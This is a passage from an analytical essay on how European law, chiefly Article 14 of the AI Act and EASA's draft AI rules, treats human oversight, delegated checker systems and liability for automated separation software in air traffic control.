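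An expert group that included EASA representatives found the approach sound and useful, but developers and service providers said it was hard to apply and asked for practical guidelines. The first step also lets each project and its stakeholders set the criteria, so two providers could follow the same cycle but require very different detection rates for the same job.

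## What European rules ask of the human, and who is responsible

No European rule sets a detection rate, so two providers do not have to meet the same one. The closest rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that humans can oversee them. Article 14 will apply to air traffic control only through aviation rules, which EASA is still drafting.

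### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

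Paragraph 3 of *Article 14* requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or do both. An air navigation service provider that buys separation software would normally be a deployer.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

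- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state

A level 3 system could offer most of this with a suitable screen, training and a working override. Stopping the system safely is harder because the aircraft keep flying. In a safe state, the aircraft in a sector would have to stay clear of each other long enough for a controller to take over.

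None of these abilities is a detection rate, so a supervisor might have all of them and still miss nine unsafe clearances in ten. The word "effectively" suggests that results matter too, but the article gives no test for them. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that organisations may rely too much on the system because they wrongly assume that human operators will detect and deal with every anomaly. If lawmakers make overly simple assumptions about oversight, the resulting duties may also be unclear.

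At level 4, the word "monitor" in Article 14 poses a difficulty, because a safeguarder on call does not monitor the clearances. But the article mainly concerns what the design allows people to do, and its requirements vary with the system's autonomy. An on-call role is therefore probably compatible with it, even if the software does not alert the safeguarder to each action, as long as the safeguarder can check at any time what the software has done and why.

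### How Article 108 brings the Act into aviation

Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under that law for AI systems that serve as safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*.

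In the same month, the EU extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including two on air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers regarded this as a technical correction, which left aviation's own authorities, approval procedures and enforcement in place.

The Commission must take Article 14 into account, but it does not have to comply with it and can adapt it to aviation. Until the Commission adopts aviation rules that take the article into account, a service provider has no direct duty under Article 14 for its separation software.

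Article 108 also carries over only Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which deals with the system itself. It leaves out Article 26, in the next section, which requires the user organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement may matter more to a safeguarder than anything in Article 14. Existing aviation rules on licensing and training fill part of the gap, although their drafters were thinking of controllers who handle the traffic themselves.

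The Act covers only AI, so it excludes software that follows only hand-written rules. Two level 4 systems could send identical clearances and leave the controller with the same job, but only the one that had learned from data would need to meet rules based on Article 14.

### EASA's first proposal

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers EASA's Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Under the Master Plan's pairing of EASA's AI levels with automation levels, it therefore includes conditional automation but not safeguarded automation.

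In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would classify AI systems by their authority and set assurance requirements by their effect on safety. Operators should understand a system's limitations and be able to "safely intervene when necessary". Organisations would have to define the operational domain, set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. These records could include how often supervisors catch errors, but EASA does not mention this measure.

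EASA would also forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers would retrain the software offline and introduce each new version as a controlled change. Until the next version, supervisors could learn how the software behaves and expect it to stay the same, and a provider's tests of its supervisors would remain relevant.

At first, EASA would limit how critical an AI system's function may be. Separation software is highly critical, so this limit could exclude it for the time being, whatever the controller's role.

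The proposal is not yet law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but Ryan gives March 2026 as the closing date, so EASA seems to have extended it. In September, the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on controller licensing and air traffic services among those affected, so the second proposal should matter more to controllers than the first.

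Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. If he is right, a level 4 system that uses AI would have at most ten years between first approval and the SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2045 target date. Deployment alone took at least ten years in earlier SESAR programmes.

### Remote and delegated oversight

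EASA's guidance on Level 3 AI is still at an earlier stage. Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, the non-binding draft of June 2026, is the last issue planned under the agency's current AI roadmap, and EASA intends to consolidate the guidance next. The consultation closed on 12 August, and as of early October the agency does not appear to have published the outcome.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. This closely resembles the on-call reading of level 4 and depends just as heavily on timely alerts.

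Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. In the night-time sector, one program might keep aircraft separated while a second checked every clearance before it went out. If the second program used radar positions instead of the aircraft's own reports, it could detect that an aircraft was 4 miles from its reported position, block the clearance and alert the controller.

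Boredom would not degrade such a checker's performance after half an hour, as it can a human's. If the checker replaced the human in the earlier risk model and missed only 10% of errors, the total would fall from about 2.8 to about 1.2 events per million hours. This assumes that the checker and the scope monitor fail independently and that the system safely handles every error the checker catches.

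A second computer does not by itself ensure independence. If the same team wrote both programs from the same documents, both might omit the letter of agreement that caused trouble in de Rooij's 2025 experiment. A separate team could compile the local rules again from the original agreements, which would cost more but might reveal the omission.

The essay also describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system clearly makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires of the system by one, though not for the most catastrophic failures. This makes sense for a system that adds protection to an existing crew, but it is harder to justify for software that replaces a supervisor, since that software needs more assurance to make up for the missing human.

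### Can a machine provide human oversight?

According to the essay, EASA designed both forms of oversight to satisfy Article 14. The best argument that delegated oversight meets Article 14 is that the article's third paragraph lets developers build oversight measures into the system. An independent checker might also serve the article's purpose of reducing risk better than a bored supervisor would.

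But the article's first paragraph requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, and the built-in measures are there to help them. The article also emphasizes risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. A second computer is one more technical safeguard, so the remaining risk is whatever gets past both computers. Under the Act, a person should be able to deal with that risk.

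If no human takes part, delegated oversight therefore replaces the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A few engineers could watch the oversight system, as Hendrickx plans for the later stages of automation at Maastricht. They would be natural persons and could have a stop button, but they would not normally judge clearances.

The case is stronger if the oversight system alerts a controller who has time to take over. The system then detects the problem, and a person decides how to respond. This is in effect remote oversight with a second, independent source of alerts. It could satisfy Article 14 if the controller has the information and control the article requires.

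Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so the Commission might be able to accept a fully automatic substitute for human oversight. If it does, it should call the second computer a substitute. If a safety case recorded that computer as "human oversight", an assessor might wrongly credit the system with having a person who could notice an unlisted problem.

### One pilot resting

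Airlines and manufacturers have considered a similar change in the cockpit, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific had studied more automation on the A350 to make this possible. Pilots' organisations called such efforts profit-driven and promised to fight them.

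EASA commissioned a study of the single-pilot concept, led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR. In 2025, the researchers concluded that they could not sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots and opposes the concept, called the final report "a clear indication that the single-pilot concept is not ready for takeoff", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The ECA's summary is broader than the finding. Failing to demonstrate equivalent safety is normally enough to prevent approval, but it does not prove that the operation is dangerous.

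The resting pilot resembles a level 4 safeguarder, because both have to respond to a call and catch up with a situation they have not followed. If the flying pilot falls ill, someone or something has to notice and wake the resting pilot, who may be slow to think clearly after sleep. A safeguarder should at least be awake, and a control centre can call in a colleague. But the airliner still has one pilot watching the automation while the other rests, whereas level 4 may have nobody watching.

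The study therefore gives providers little reason to expect easy approval for level 4. They would have to show that the software and an on-call controller together are as safe as the current arrangement.

### Who answers for a silent action?

If the night-time software silently climbed one airliner into the path of another and they lost separation, the controller could say that the system never prompted them to supervise it. The service provider could say that it bought approved software, and the manufacturer could blame the provider for setting the software's scope badly. EASA suggests that authorities ask who "remains responsible for the decision or action" under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question.

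A sensible starting point is to ask who could have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudged traffic inside its scope | Manufacturer | The same error in a replay of the traffic |
| The scope lacked a local rule | Service provider | The rule in a letter of agreement but not in the scope |
| The request came too late | Service provider, which accepted the time budget | When the request came and when separation was lost |
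| One controller received two requests at once | Service provider, which set the roster | Two requests open at the same time |
| A controller with enough time ignored a request | Controller | A clear request and no response |

More than one party may be at fault. A manufacturer might have warned the provider that the software needed every local rule, or might have left the provider to find out. The provider usually has the most control overall because it chooses the software, the scope and the staffing.

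Injured people may also have a claim against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. For silent separation software, the defect and its link to the harm could be hard to prove without the system's records.

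The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* cites a US rule, 91.3(a), that makes the pilot in command both responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. A safeguarder who has "limited" authority and cannot see how the software reaches its decisions is in a much weaker position.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people in such positions absorb blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish drew on case histories, such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, which can show how this happens but not how often.

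An air traffic accident shows that courts can hold people other than the operator responsible. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. At the control centre in Zurich, one controller was working at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. In 2004, a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the service provider, Skyguide, including three managers.

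Elish's argument is most worrying for level 3, where a supervisor formally watches every decision and can override it. An investigator may therefore ask why the supervisor let an unsafe clearance stand. The experiments suggest that people often miss the errors of software that is usually right. If the provider knew this and still relied on the supervisor, it is unfair to leave the supervisor with the blame.

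At level 4, an on-call safeguarder has a better defence, because their duty to supervise starts with the request. The Master Plan weakens this defence by describing the system as operating "under the supervision of the human". The plan is not law, but a lawyer could quote this phrase to argue that the safeguarder should have been watching. The provider's rules should therefore state when the duty to supervise begins.

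### What pilots and controllers want

ECA and IFALPA, two pilots' groups, argue in their December 2025 joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that AI should present options and never "a fixed outcome". The pilot should choose which option to use, if any, and start its execution. This would allow level 1 of the Master Plan, decision support. It would rule out level 3 and even level 2, where the system proposes a single solution and decides when to carry it out.

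The ECA and IFALPA say less about controllers. They want controllers to be able to audit, adjust and challenge an AI system's output, and a human always to have final authority. In Halldale's article, the ECA also cautioned against rules that might appear to give AI operational authority, "even limited". A level 4 system conflicts with this because it takes all decisions within its scope.

The strongest argument from the pilot associations ECA and IFALPA is that people who remain accountable for the results should have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. The associations also warn that if a pilot and an AI system share decisions, unclear liability may lead people to make choices that avoid blame. A controller, for example, might make traffic less safe by overriding sound clearances to show that they were paying attention, or by leaving a doubtful one alone so that any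 accident would be blamed on the software.

There are two ways to match control and accountability. ECA and IFALPA would keep both with the human. A provider could instead take responsibility for silent actions and hold the controller accountable only for interventions and for responding to requests. This would address the objection about unfair blame, but not the two groups' view that a human should make the decisions.

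Their argument about safety is less convincing. A person with final authority can stop only the errors they notice, and IFALPA itself wants pilots to be continuously aware of automated systems and able to override them instantly. Continuous awareness is much harder to guarantee than the ability to override, especially over a long, quiet shift.

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a standing policy on automation that comes closer to the controller's situation. IFATCA wants controllers to keep overall control of the system and remain active rather than passive users of it, which is hard to reconcile with an on-call safeguarder. It also wants the law to define controllers' responsibilities clearly when they work with automation, which is a sensible condition for introducing level 4 at all.

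Many others in aviation share some of these doubts. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, 66.7% of respondents to an EASA survey on AI ethics rejected at least one of its scenarios. This is a weak measure of opposition, since a respondent could reject one scenario and accept all the others. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* adds that respondents worried about losing their skills and that most called for robust regulation.

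### Capacity and staffing

In its reply to the professional groups, EASA agrees that the human role has to be clear and workable, with proper training, alerts and means of recovery. But it argues that some uses of AI reduce risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. A rule that limited AI to offering options would give up some of those benefits. For example, it would prohibit an independent checker from blocking an unsafe clearance.

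Service providers and the SESAR Joint Undertaking rely more on arguments about capacity. Handing simple flights to ARGOS at Maastricht could increase the centre's capacity and also improve controllers' work, since they would spend less time on routine clearances. It does not determine who is responsible for the flights they no longer handle.

The effect on safety depends partly on how a provider uses the controller time that automation saves. If software handles most of the night traffic, the provider could keep two controllers on duty and let one do other work nearby. Or it could roster only one, which would save more money but leave nobody to take the second pair of aircraft in a case like the earlier head-on example.
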